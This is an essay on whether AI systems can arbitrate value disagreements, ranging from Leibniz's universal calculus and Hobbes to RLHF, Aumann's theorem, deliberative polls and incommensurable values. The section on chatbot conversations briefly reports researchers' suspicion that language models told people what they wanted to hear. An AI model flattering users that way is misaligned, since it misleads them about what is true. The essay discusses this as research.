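# Can AI systems settle disagreements about values by computation?

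## What would it mean to settle a disagreement about values by calculation?

A value disagreement is a dispute that would remain, at least in part, if the parties agreed on all the relevant facts. Two town councillors may accept the same forecast of how a bypass will affect traffic, noise and an old wood, and still disagree about whether the town should build it. People handle such disputes by arguing, bargaining, voting or going to court. Some philosophers have hoped for a procedure like arithmetic, which gives the same answer to everyone who follows its rules. The best-known version of that hope comes from the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). The idea is now a practical one, because people put moral questions to AI systems and researchers have built systems that combine conflicting preferences or draft compromises. Here, "AI arbiter" means any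 such system when people use it to settle a dispute, whether by a verdict, a combined ranking or an agreed text.

### A language to calculate in

Leibniz, in *The True Method*, a short French manuscript probably from 1677, asked why mathematicians manage to end their quarrels when other scholars do not. His answer was that mathematics is cheap to test. If someone offers a false theorem, a calculation with ink and paper will expose it, and nobody has to follow the proof. Experiments in physics are difficult and expensive, and in metaphysics they are impossible without a miracle. But the mathematician's tests, he noticed, never touch the things themselves. To check that 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105, nobody lays out 365 piles of 1,677 stones. One works on the symbols, for instance by casting out nines: add up the digits of each number until a single digit remains, which gives 3 and 5 for the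 factors and 6 for the product. Since 3 times 5 is 15, and the digits of 15 also add up to 6, the result passes. (The test misses some errors. Swap two digits of the product and it still passes.)

If people had symbols for all their thoughts, as exact as numerals are for numbers, they could check arguments in any subject as they check arithmetic, to the extent that the subject depends on reasoning. If anyone doubted a result, Leibniz would reply "Let us calculate, sir", and the two of them would work it out with pen and ink.

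*The Universal Characteristic* (Couturat, 2012), a translated chapter from a study of Leibniz's logic, explains that each simple idea was to have its own sign, and each complex idea a combination of signs showing how simpler ideas make it up. Rules for manipulating the signs would then replace steps in reasoning, so that people could reason mechanically, as they do in algebra. This required an inventory of the simple ideas, an "alphabet of human thoughts", which Leibniz meant to provide in a vast encyclopedia. He worked on the encyclopedia throughout his life, but the project failed (Couturat, 2012, *The Encyclopedia*).

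In drafts of 1679, Leibniz tried using numbers as the signs. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", which he defined as rational animal, is 6, and the fact that 2 divides 6 evenly shows that every man is an animal. With this method, two people who disagree about whether a tax is just can calculate together once they give "just" the same number, which requires them to agree on the simpler ideas that make up justice. If one defines justice in terms of desert and the other in terms of need, both can calculate correctly and still disagree.

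Leibniz wrote that he always qualifies his claim about calculation by saying that it settles only what reasoning can establish from the information given. Experience has to supply the material. When there are too few facts for a certain answer, calculation can still find the most probable one, and he thought this would be of extraordinary help even in politics and medicine. What the qualification means for values depends on where information about the good is supposed to come from. Leibniz expected moral philosophy to follow from a secure metaphysics, a knowledge of God and the soul. People who do not share a metaphysics do not have those common premises to calculate from.

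### A proof of who should be king

Leibniz had already tried a version of the method on a current political question. John II Casimir of Poland abdicated in September 1668, and the Polish nobility had to elect a successor. The leading foreign candidates were the Tsar or one of his sons, the French prince of Condé, Charles of Lorraine, and Philip William, Count Palatine of Neuburg. Leibniz's patron, Baron Boineburg, was to go to Warsaw as Neuburg's envoy and wanted something in print. Leibniz, aged twenty-two, worked all winter on a treatise of about 350 pages, which he passed off as the work of a Lithuanian named Georgius Ulicovius. According to *Leibniz's Model of Political Thinking* (Voisé, 1967), he complained in the preface that people had exact demonstrations about clocks but only speeches about the welfare of nations.

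The treatise has the form of a geometry book. Sixty propositions, most of them resting on chains of syllogisms, lead to four conclusions. According to *Logika w służbie polityki* (Sopiński, 2017), these are that electing the Muscovite, Condé or the Lorrainer would not be useful, and that electing Neuburg would be. Voisé analysed one of the chains, in which Leibniz tries to prove that the good of the Polish republic coincides with the good of its nobility. Leibniz argues that the nobles control the diet because they control its votes, and that they control the republic because the diet represents it. He concludes that the republic and the nobility are one legal person, so what is good for one is good for the other. He left out a premise he needs to reach the last stage, that a legal person is identical with whoever controls it, and Voisé finds that premise dubious at the least.

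Proposition LX, against electing a native Pole, is even odder. Leibniz argues that a native will know Polish affairs better than a foreigner, so he will know the Poles' faults, and therefore how to harm them and reduce their liberty, and that people do more easily what they know how to do. The first step could equally begin a proof in favour of a native. Voisé also points out that Leibniz knew who his client was before he started writing. Voisé writes the syllogisms out in full and shows that they can take a valid form, but every judgement that a Polish elector might have contested is in a premise.

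The electors probably never saw the book. The Academy edition of Leibniz's *Sämtliche Schriften und Briefe* (1983) traces its progress through the letters of Boineburg and Neuburg. The manuscript went to Königsberg on 1 April 1669. On 30 April Neuburg's agent there promised the book within a fortnight, but on 7 May he reported that the town's single press would hardly finish in five weeks. The electoral diet had opened in Warsaw on 2 May. On 19 June it rejected all the foreigners and chose a native, Michał Korybut Wiśniowiecki, the kind of king that Proposition LX ruled out. According to Sopiński, Neuburg's side circulated the closing pages, which made no impression among the other pamphlets. The edition's editors found handwritten copies of those pages in Munich but no printed one. Either way, the defeat is poor evidence of how voters respond to a proof, because so few of them can have read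 it.

### Weighing reasons

At about the same time, Leibniz was using a different image, a pair of scales for weighing the reasons for and against. He wrote that an art of weighing reasons exactly would be worth more than the art of making gold. In *The Balance of Reason*, Dascal draws three tasks from Leibniz's notes. The first is to level the scales, so that prejudice or interest does not tilt them beforehand. The second is to test the weights, which are the propositions offered as reasons. The third is to establish a correct procedure for weighing, a theory of which conclusions follow from which premises and how strongly.

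Dascal argues that the picture of weighing reasons on scales permits two conceptions of rationality and that Leibniz developed both. On the "hard" conception, which includes the universal language, the scales should give a conclusive answer to every question. On the "soft" conception, they will often only incline to one side, which justifies a preference that later reasons may overturn. The argument for needing the soft kind is that, before any formal rule can apply, a judge has to tell relevant points from irrelevant ones, separate quarrels about words from quarrels about substance, strike out repetitions and fill gaps in what each party has said. Dascal holds that these abilities can't be reduced to formal rules. Leibniz himself liked the old saying that reasons are "not to be counted but to be weighed", and he remarked that a fully formal disputation would spend several days on one syllogism.

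These remarks only partly support Dascal. The complaint about syllogisms is that they take too long, and a faster calculator would fix that. Leibniz wrote that no one had yet devised scales for weighing probable reasons, though jurists had come closest with their rules on presumption and the burden of proof. He seems to have thought such scales were possible. But he plainly knew that he did not have them, and that people must make decisions in the meantime.

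There is also an old sceptical worry, which Dascal takes from the Pyrrhonists of antiquity: perfect scales may simply come to rest level, with equally good reasons in both pans, and then they decide nothing. (Whether scales are even the right instrument for incommensurable options, of which neither is better and which are not equally good either, is a further difficulty.)

### Whose calculation?

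Thomas Hobbes, whom the young Leibniz admired, had raised a more political objection. In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan* (1651), he considers a simple calculation, adding up an account. When two people reach different totals, he argues, they must voluntarily accept an arbitrator's reason as right reason and abide by his decision. Otherwise they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided, because nature provides no right reason to which both can appeal. He also argues that a total is not correct just because many people agree on it. He mocks people who demand that right reason be the judge but mean their own reason, comparing them to card players who treat their longest suit as trumps after trumps have been fixed.

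In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), Hobbes says that mathematics escapes controversy because it compares only figures and motions, where truth and people's interests do not conflict. On questions of right and profit they can conflict, and as often as reason goes against a man there, "so oft will a man be against reason".

Leibniz knew Hobbes's objection and replied, in a passage that Dascal quotes, that people may be able to choose right reason as their judge, at least on some questions. He is right about arithmetic, because anyone can check a sum by redoing it or casting out nines, and an arbitrator who insisted on the wrong total would persuade nobody. But Hobbes's point still applies to the choice of which calculation to do. If the parties cannot agree on the premises, or on what the word "just" should mean, a flawless derivation will not settle their dispute, and to get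 a decision they need a person or procedure that they have agreed to obey. The medieval Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull, whose work Leibniz knew, had met the same difficulty when he looked for a way to argue with Muslims without assuming Christian doctrine. He put principles such as goodness, greatness, wisdom and truth on concentric discs and turned the discs to generate combinations for debate. On the reading that Sopiński follows, Llull was aware that people have to agree on the rules for reaching the truth before they can agree on what is true.

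A century after Leibniz, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a moral calculation that required a measure of pleasure and pain but no universal language. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he told legislators to estimate each pleasure or pain an act would cause by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, and to allow for the further pleasures and pains likely to follow from it. They should then subtract the pains from the pleasures for each person affected and add up the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he meant it as a standard for real deliberation to approach. The arithmetic is trivial once the numbers exist, but repeating it would not persuade someone who believes that a promise binds even when breaking it would please everybody more, because his disagreement is not about the arithmetic.

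### What a language model computes

The AI systems that people consult today do not work as either man planned. Most of them are large language models. A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. It takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this to build an answer. To train the model, engineers feed it an enormous collection of writing and adjust the numbers so that the pieces that actually came next receive higher probabilities. The collection includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and quarrels on internet forums. A model trained this way can follow a moral question with something that reads like a considered reply, though nobody has given it a definition of justice.

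A model trained only on text learns to continue text, not to give advice, so developers usually add a training stage based on human judgement. People read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much people will like it. Suppose the question is whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and most readers prefer an answer that weighs loyalty against fairness to one that lectures. The reward model will then tend to give higher scores to answers that weigh competing values, even on questions no reader has judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, which people are predicted to like but which are not necessarily right.

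All of this is literally calculation, since a computer does only arithmetic between the question and the reply. But it lacks the feature Leibniz cared about most, that a doubter could go through the working and find the mistake. This was possible in his language because every sign stood for an idea. Repeating a language model's billions of multiplications would confirm that the computer multiplied correctly, but it wouldn't show whether the friend deserves to be reported. The model can also write out an argument, which people then examine in the old way, by reading it and deciding whether they accept the premises.

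### Four jobs for an arbiter

"Settling a dispute" can mean several different things. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients. Some staff would give it to the younger patient, and others to the one who has waited longer.

The hospital might use an AI system for adjudication, asking it to choose the patient and expecting both camps to accept its verdict. Or the hospital might ask the staff or the public for their own judgements and have the system combine them using an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings or judgements into one collective result. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) describes a proposal of this sort for kidney exchanges by Freedman and colleagues. They asked people which patient characteristics should count and how these trade off against each other, condensed the replies into a single weight for each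 combination of characteristics, and used the weights to improve the algorithm that matches donors with patients.

In mediation, the system might draft a rule for allocating kidneys that both camps could accept, but the staff would decide whether to adopt, amend or reject it. The Habermas Machine, a language-model system that writes statements for groups of people with opposing views, does this kind of work. Finally, the system might predict the agreement the staff would reach if they discussed the matter, and the hospital might act on that prediction without holding the discussion.

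How to tell whether the system has done badly depends on the job. A verdict is bad if it gives the kidney to the wrong patient, but the two camps already disagree about which patient that is. A combined ranking is bad if it misrepresents the judgements that went into it, whatever one thinks of those judgements. Staff can judge a draft rule by reading it. The only direct test of a predicted agreement is to hold the discussion, after which the hospital no longer needs the prediction. Robinson imagines a system that looks for decisions, and rationalisations of them, that it predicts people are most likely to accept. She writes that many would be rightly uneasy at being subject to it.

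### Theory, compromise or evidence

Even when the job is clear, the designer has to decide how to handle the disagreement itself. Robinson, a philosopher, starts with two easy cases. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. There is a fact of the matter, so a sensible arbiter treats their opinions as evidence about it, and can ignore Alice's opinion if it already knows the cinema is closed. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is mistaken about anything, so the arbiter looks for a fair compromise. The third case is harder. Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks there is no such duty. Both would love the holiday, but they want to go only if going is morally permissible. They disagree about more than what they want, yet nobody can look up the answer the way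 one can look up the cinema's opening hours.

An arbiter could handle Emma and Fred by applying a moral theory, which Robinson calls a moral solution. In the crudest version, the designer programs in the theory she believes, and Robinson finds hardly anyone who recommends this. More careful versions look for principles that people already share, perhaps human rights, or for principles that people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Rawls. But people share few principles, and the appeal to hypothetical agreement is itself open to dispute, because people can disagree about whether Rawls's choosers would pick a given principle and why a choice that nobody made should bind those who want something else.

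Compromise solutions take the conflicting views as input and look for a fair outcome, for example by voting or by treating each view as a goal and trying to serve them all at once. Robinson reports that AI researchers prefer these solutions, probably in part because they tend to see moral disagreements as conflicts between preferences. She does not think this settles the matter. Compromise can be the right response even if there are moral truths, and none of the methods she examines can guarantee that everyone will accept the result.

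An epistemic solution treats the disagreement as evidence of what is morally true. Most proposals have the arbiter assign probabilities to the rival views and choose the act with the best expected moral value. Suppose Emma's view and Fred's view each have a probability of one half, going on holiday in breach of a real duty counts as −100, and giving the money away needlessly counts as −5. The figures are invented, but the structure is Robinson's. Going on holiday then has an expected value of −50 and donating −2.5, so they should donate. With these stakes, donating remains the better choice unless the probability of Emma's view falls below 1 in 21, a little under 5 per cent. Fred could reasonably object that the choice of −100 decided the argument against him.

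An arbiter can use the same set of opinions to seek a fair compromise or an epistemic solution, and both may lead to the same decision. But if the arbiter has its own reasons to think one party is wrong, it should discount that party's view when seeking the truth, as it discounts Alice's opinion about the cinema, and keep counting it when seeking a fair compromise. It is also not obvious that having more opinions helps to find moral truth as it helps to estimate a quantity. Robinson notes that a vote on the laws of physics would produce folk physics, and a vote on morality might produce folk morality.

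One argument for compromise is that it assumes less than an epistemic solution, which presupposes moral facts that many people doubt exist. If an arbiter may not rely on any contested moral claim, compromise seems to be the only option left. Robinson is not convinced, because people also disagree about which method an arbiter should use. If that too is a moral question, a ban on contested moral claims rules out every method, including compromise. She proposes that designers frame the choice in terms of moral risk.

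## How much of the disagreement is about facts?

People who disagree about a policy often disagree about both what it will do and how much its effects matter. An arbiter may be able to settle the first question with evidence, just as Robinson's Alice and Bob can find out whether the cinema is open. The second depends on the weights people give to outcomes, which evidence about what will happen does not determine. How much of a dispute an arbiter could settle with evidence therefore depends on how much of it is about facts.

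### Beliefs and weights

Suppose a country is considering a lower speed limit, which would cost drivers 1,000,000 hours a year and save k lives. Grace would accept up to 20,000 hours of delay to save one life. Henry would accept up to 500,000. (Assume for now that lives and hours can go on one scale at all.) If w is the number of hours a person would trade for a life, that person favours the lower limit when

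w × k > 1,000,000.

Grace therefore favours the limit if it saves more than 50 lives a year, and Henry favours it if it saves more than 2. If they agree that it would save one life, both oppose it, and if they agree that it would save 80, both favour it. But if they agree that it would save 10, Henry favours it and Grace opposes it, even though they have no factual dispute left. A better study that moved the figure to 12 wouldn't change either position.

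In practice they would probably start with different estimates. Say Grace expects the limit to save 10 lives and opposes it, while Henry expects it to save 100 and supports it. If the true figure is 100, Grace changes her mind and they agree. If it is 10, Henry still supports the limit, even though his estimate was ten times too high. Learning the true figure could therefore end the dispute or leave it unresolved, and nobody can tell which beforehand. This makes it hard to say what percentage of a disagreement is factual.

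Information can also start a dispute. If Grace believed the limit would save 80 lives and Henry believed it would save 5, both would vote for it. Once they agreed on 5, Grace would vote against it.

Beliefs and weights also can't always be separated this cleanly. Henry's 500,000 hours come to about 57 years, and Grace's 20,000 to a little over two. If Grace chose her figure because she thinks most people who die on the roads were close to death anyway, statistics on the victims' ages might change it. So a stated trade-off may partly reflect a factual disagreement. If she has seen the statistics and keeps her figure, it is hard to think of another fact about roads that would change her mind.

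### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann published a well-known argument that rational people ought to end up agreeing about facts in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. Each then learns something and revises the probability of some event A to a new figure, called a posterior. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for A are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal, even if the two people haven't shown each other their evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

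To prove this, let P be the narrowest event that is common knowledge between the two people. P divides into cases according to what the first person might have learned. Her posterior for A is the same number, q₁, in every case, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Since the probability of A is q₁ in every part of P, it is also q₁ given P as a whole. The same reasoning about the second person shows that the probability of A given P is q₂. They share a prior, so this probability has only one value, and q₁ = q₂.

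Aumann illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep announcing revised figures until these match. Knowing each other's figures is not enough to guarantee agreement. In another of his examples, one person puts a probability at 1/2 and the other puts it at 1/3. Each knows both figures, but they can go on disagreeing because the second person is unsure whether the first knows the 1/3.

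These are strong assumptions. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other's opinions disagree heartily about probabilities. This might count against the common prior, though he thought systematic biases could also explain it. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four more assumptions that the proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. For instance, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each revises it by the standard rule for conditional probabilities. Lederman weakens the four one at a time and constructs cases where people with the same prior have common knowledge of each other's posteriors and still differ. So if two road-safety experts still give different estimates of k after a long discussion, that alone doesn't show that either is irrational.

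Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only probabilities. Grace and Henry could exchange estimates until both expected 10 lives and still want opposite things, because w is not a probability and does not appear in the proof. One could try to include w by assigning a probability to the claim that the limit ought to be lower, as Robinson's epistemic solutions do with moral views. The theorem would then apply if Grace and Henry had the same prior over moral claims, but people with different values have no obvious reason to share one. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi for the view that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. This is plausible for coins, but it is much harder to say what information would move Grace from 20,000 hours to 500,000.

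### Deep disagreement

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the American philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that ordinary argument works because the parties share many background beliefs and commitments, including some about what counts as a reason. A disagreement is deep when the parties clash over that background. Opponents on abortion can agree about when a heartbeat begins and when a foetus could survive outside the womb, and still disagree about its moral status. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot resolve such a dispute because it needs premises that both sides accept, although other kinds of persuasion may still change people's minds. He did not mean that every bitter dispute is deep, since people can be furious with each other about something they both know how to check.

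Grace and Henry are close by this standard. They agree on weighing lives against hours but differ over a number. Someone who thinks a state may never trade lives for convenience would reject the formula altogether.

In *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986), Andrew Lugg replied to Fogelin that people often produce common ground by arguing, so they don't need to have all of it beforehand. They can set the contested principle aside and reason from related claims they both accept. The philosopher Richard Feldman later argued that two people who find their reasons evenly matched can both suspend judgement, and that this is a rational way to resolve their disagreement. Feldman's answer doesn't help a government much, because it has to set a speed limit even if everyone suspends judgement. Lugg's answer is partly a prediction about what happens when opponents talk, and researchers have some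 evidence on that.

### After a weekend of discussion

Much of the evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers survey a representative sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. Participants then talk in small moderated groups, put questions to competing experts, and answer the survey again in private. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll in September 2019 that brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. A comparison group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. The voters rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and on 26 of these Democrats and Republicans began at opposite poles.

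The two parties moved closer on 22 of the 26, and significantly so on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). The size of the movement varied a lot, as some average ratings from Fishkin and colleagues show:

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
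| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.06 | 3.7 → 4.54 | 5.21 → 4.52 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The gap between the parties narrowed by 38 per cent on refugees and by 13 per cent on the Paris agreement. It widened slightly on the Green New Deal, though not significantly. The parties still ended between 1.8 and 5 points apart on the eleven polarised proposals on immigration and the environment.

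The part of the gap that closed may have involved values as well as facts, because participants received more than information that weekend. Fishkin and colleagues mention earlier experiments that tested parts of the process separately, in which people who got only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News that participants developed empathy for each other. Hearing how a policy would affect the person across the table can change how much someone cares about that effect as easily as it changes their factual beliefs. The remaining gap may still be partly factual, since nobody learns everything relevant about immigration in four days. There is also some doubt about how long the effect lasted. A discussion question on the educational website PolicyEd (2022) presupposes that participants eventually went back to their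 old views.

A later poll comes closer to separating factual beliefs from weights. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) covers 962 Americans who discussed climate and energy in 2021, in video groups run by an automated moderator. Besides rating policies, they answered four questions about whether climate change is a real problem and three about how worried they were. People whose factual beliefs shifted most towards seeing a problem also tended to shift most towards favouring climate action, as did people whose worry increased most. Those who began most opposed to climate policies changed their factual beliefs most. Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more.

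This suggests that a fair part of the American dispute about climate policy is factual, probably more than in most disputes. However, the researchers could not assign changes of belief at random, so some participants may have become more supportive of the policies first and then adjusted their beliefs to fit. Worry is also an imperfect measure of weight, because it depends on how bad someone expects things to get as well as on how much they mind.

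### After ten minutes with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a language model changes people's views in the way that a Deliberative Poll does. The study used 65 policy proposals from four American polls and recruited 4,088 US participants, each of whom talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters were to discuss a policy topic, such as tax reform or how human-like chatbots should be, and the rest were to discuss travel. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone. According to the supplement, the only standing instruction for the policy conversations was to keep the model's name and maker secret. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said their views had changed.

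Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too. This association was statistically significant for the questions on US politics (p = 0.02) and on AI chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of it among people who had talked about travel. The p-values are good evidence that the association is not due to chance, but they do not measure how strong it is. It made little difference which of the six models a person talked to.

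But the chats did not bring the parties together. The average distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale in the polls, but rose by 0.03 in the chats, which is indistinguishable from no change. We would expect the chat result if both sides had learned the same facts and kept their own weights. When Grace and Henry both raise their estimates of the lives saved, both become more favorable to the lower limit, and the distance between them can stay the same. If that is what happened, facts can shift a whole population's views on an issue while leaving most of the disagreement between its two camps in place.

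There are other explanations, though. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, they acknowledge that their results cannot show what in the conversations changed people's views. It could have been a faulty argument or a one-sided account.

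### A factual dispute that hardly moves

Whether fraud changed the outcome of the 2020 US presidential election is a question of fact, but evidence did little to change the minds of people who believed claims of fraud. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed such claims. Each participant described the evidence that had convinced them, and a language model then tried to change their mind by responding to that evidence. For comparison, the model told some participants in the first experiment that they were wrong without offering evidence, and debated cats and dogs with some participants in the second.

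Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that fraud had changed the result. Their ratings were 3.7 points lower after the tailored factual conversation than after the bare contradiction in the first experiment, and 3.6 points lower than after the conversation about pets in the second. The first experiment also included a version that appealed to each person's stated values, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the factual one. Neither version reliably changed how participants felt about the opposing party. Hopkins and colleagues report that the firmest believers changed their ratings most, but they found no reliable difference in several supplementary analyses. In a similar experiment, reported in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, most people's views afterward were indistinguishable from their views at the start.

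So a dispute can be entirely factual and still persist after a patient, well-informed conversation about the facts. An arbiter that presented the evidence and attributed any remaining disagreement to values would get this case badly wrong. Some of these disputes may be deep in Fogelin's sense without being about values, if the parties don't agree on which officials, courts or newspapers to believe.

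### Moderation without new facts

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which a language model held a "Socratic" dialogue, prompting people to spell out the arguments for their own position. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a plan for what appears to be the first of these experiments, on whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. In the plan, the model mainly asks open questions and gives no answers or opinions of its own. Other participants write a paragraph by themselves, talk to a model about their feelings, or get help with their grammar.

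People with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after these alternatives. In the second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, they also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments than people who received only grammar correction. Analysis of the transcripts linked the moderation to people considering other perspectives, not to improvement in their arguments. Only some of the effects remained after a month.

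If the model only asked questions, it gave these people no new information about guns or abortion, yet their views shifted. Perhaps they remembered an outcome they had been leaving out, as a driver might think about the speed limit for years without considering cyclists. In that case, they would not have learned a new fact or, strictly, changed how much weight they gave an outcome. Whatever the explanation, the shift is a reason not to attribute all the changes of view in a Deliberative Poll to facts.

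The moderation was largest on abortion, Fogelin's own example of a deep disagreement. This seems to support Lugg, but of the three issues in the second experiment, abortion was also the one on which Democrats and Republicans agreed most at the start. These participants may therefore have had much more in common than the opponents Fogelin had in mind.

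## Can values that differ in kind be put on one scale?

In the speed-limit example, Grace and Henry could each name a number of hours that was worth one life. Plenty of people would refuse to name one. Some would just find the question distasteful, but others might think no such number exists. If they are right, a calculating arbiter has a problem even when everybody agrees about the facts, and even when it has only one person to satisfy.

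### The small-improvement argument

Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) describes a student in wartime France who had to choose between leaving to join the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who badly needed him. Neither option struck the student as better, but that does not necessarily mean they were equally good. If they had been, he might as well have tossed a coin.

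The argument against this conclusion goes back to the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Let A be joining the Free French and B staying at home. Now imagine A+, which is the same as A except that the student would get a slightly more useful post. Then:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
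4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The last step works because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If two jobs are equally good, adding £10 a year to the pay of one makes it the better job. But a slightly more useful post would not end the student's difficulty. His options are therefore incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The term comes from Greek geometry. Andersson and Herlitz recount in *Value Incommensurability* that the Pythagoreans were dismayed to find that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers.

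The completeness axiom of standard decision theory requires that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The student's case violates it. This matters for calculation because a utility function, which gives every option a number and better options higher numbers, cannot represent his judgements. Suppose some utility function u could. If u(A) and u(B) differed, u would contradict the first premise. If they were equal, u(A+), which must be higher than u(A), would also be higher than u(B), and this would contradict the third. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* concludes more generally that incommensurable items do not even have positions in a single ranking, let alone distances between them.

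Rabinowicz notes that a list of numbers for each option might still work. Suppose joining scores 8 for the war effort and 2 for the mother's welfare, while staying scores 2 and 8. One option counts as better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. With the better post, joining scores 9 and 2, which beats 8 and 2 but still neither beats nor loses to 2 and 8. These scores accurately represent the student's position, but he still doesn't know which option to choose.

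The argument depends on its third premise, which is a judgement about a particular case. Someone who thought the student's options were exactly balanced would reject that premise and tell him to take the better post.

### Different values, easy choices

Options that involve different values can still be commensurable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The two goods are very different, but the choice is easy. Similarly, Grace and Henry each value both lives and time, and each can rank any two speed limits. Conversely, a person who cared only about pleasure might be unable to rank pleasures of very different quality.

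Regret is also poor evidence. In an example from the philosopher James Griffin, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream can choose two scoops of it and still miss the chocolate. It also matters in what respect people compare the options. The student could easily say which option was better for the war effort, and a computer might help him estimate by how much. But asking only about the war would already favour one side.

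Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses the plurality of values to argue against fixing an AI system's values in advance. He starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality can conflict and have no common measure. Because a utility function puts everything in a single order, Spizzirri argues, it has to weight values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting orders from one context to another, or leave some values out. He adds that better data would not help, because there are no correct weights to discover.

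Spizzirri is too quick to draw a conclusion about options from a claim about values. Even if liberty and equality have no common measure, people may be able to rank every pair of policies that a government is actually considering. To show that they can't, Spizzirri needs something like the small-improvement argument for particular policies. But if that argument works for even one pair, he is right that no utility function represents human values completely.

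### What a hard choice might be

Philosophers who share the student's reaction disagree about what explains it, and the explanation affects what an arbiter could do for him.

Joseph Raz, who popularized the small-improvement test with the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, thought that such options cannot be compared. There is good reason to choose either, so either choice is justified. An arbiter could then rule out any option that is worse than another and let people pick from the rest, but it would need to keep track of their earlier choices. Suppose a clarinettist moves to a legal career, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. If neither musical career is better or worse than the legal one, each move is permissible, but she ends up with a worse musical career than she started with. A council that consulted the arbiter about one decision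 at a time could leave its town worse off in the same way.

Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. A person who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month may be indignant at the offer itself, whatever the amount. On his account, someone who does put companionship and money on one scale is no longer capable of that kind of companionship, though they have made no error of reasoning. An arbiter that asked married couples to put a price on their companionship would therefore be asking them to give up part of the companionship it was trying to measure.

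Ruth Chang argues that many hard options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity. She thinks that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. It seems odd that one small step up the series could make comparison impossible, so he should be comparable with Michelangelo too. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap by removing grains one at a time. If Chang is right, the student's given reasons don't settle his choice, but he can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. A computer could tell him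 that the options are on a par, but he would have to make the commitment himself.

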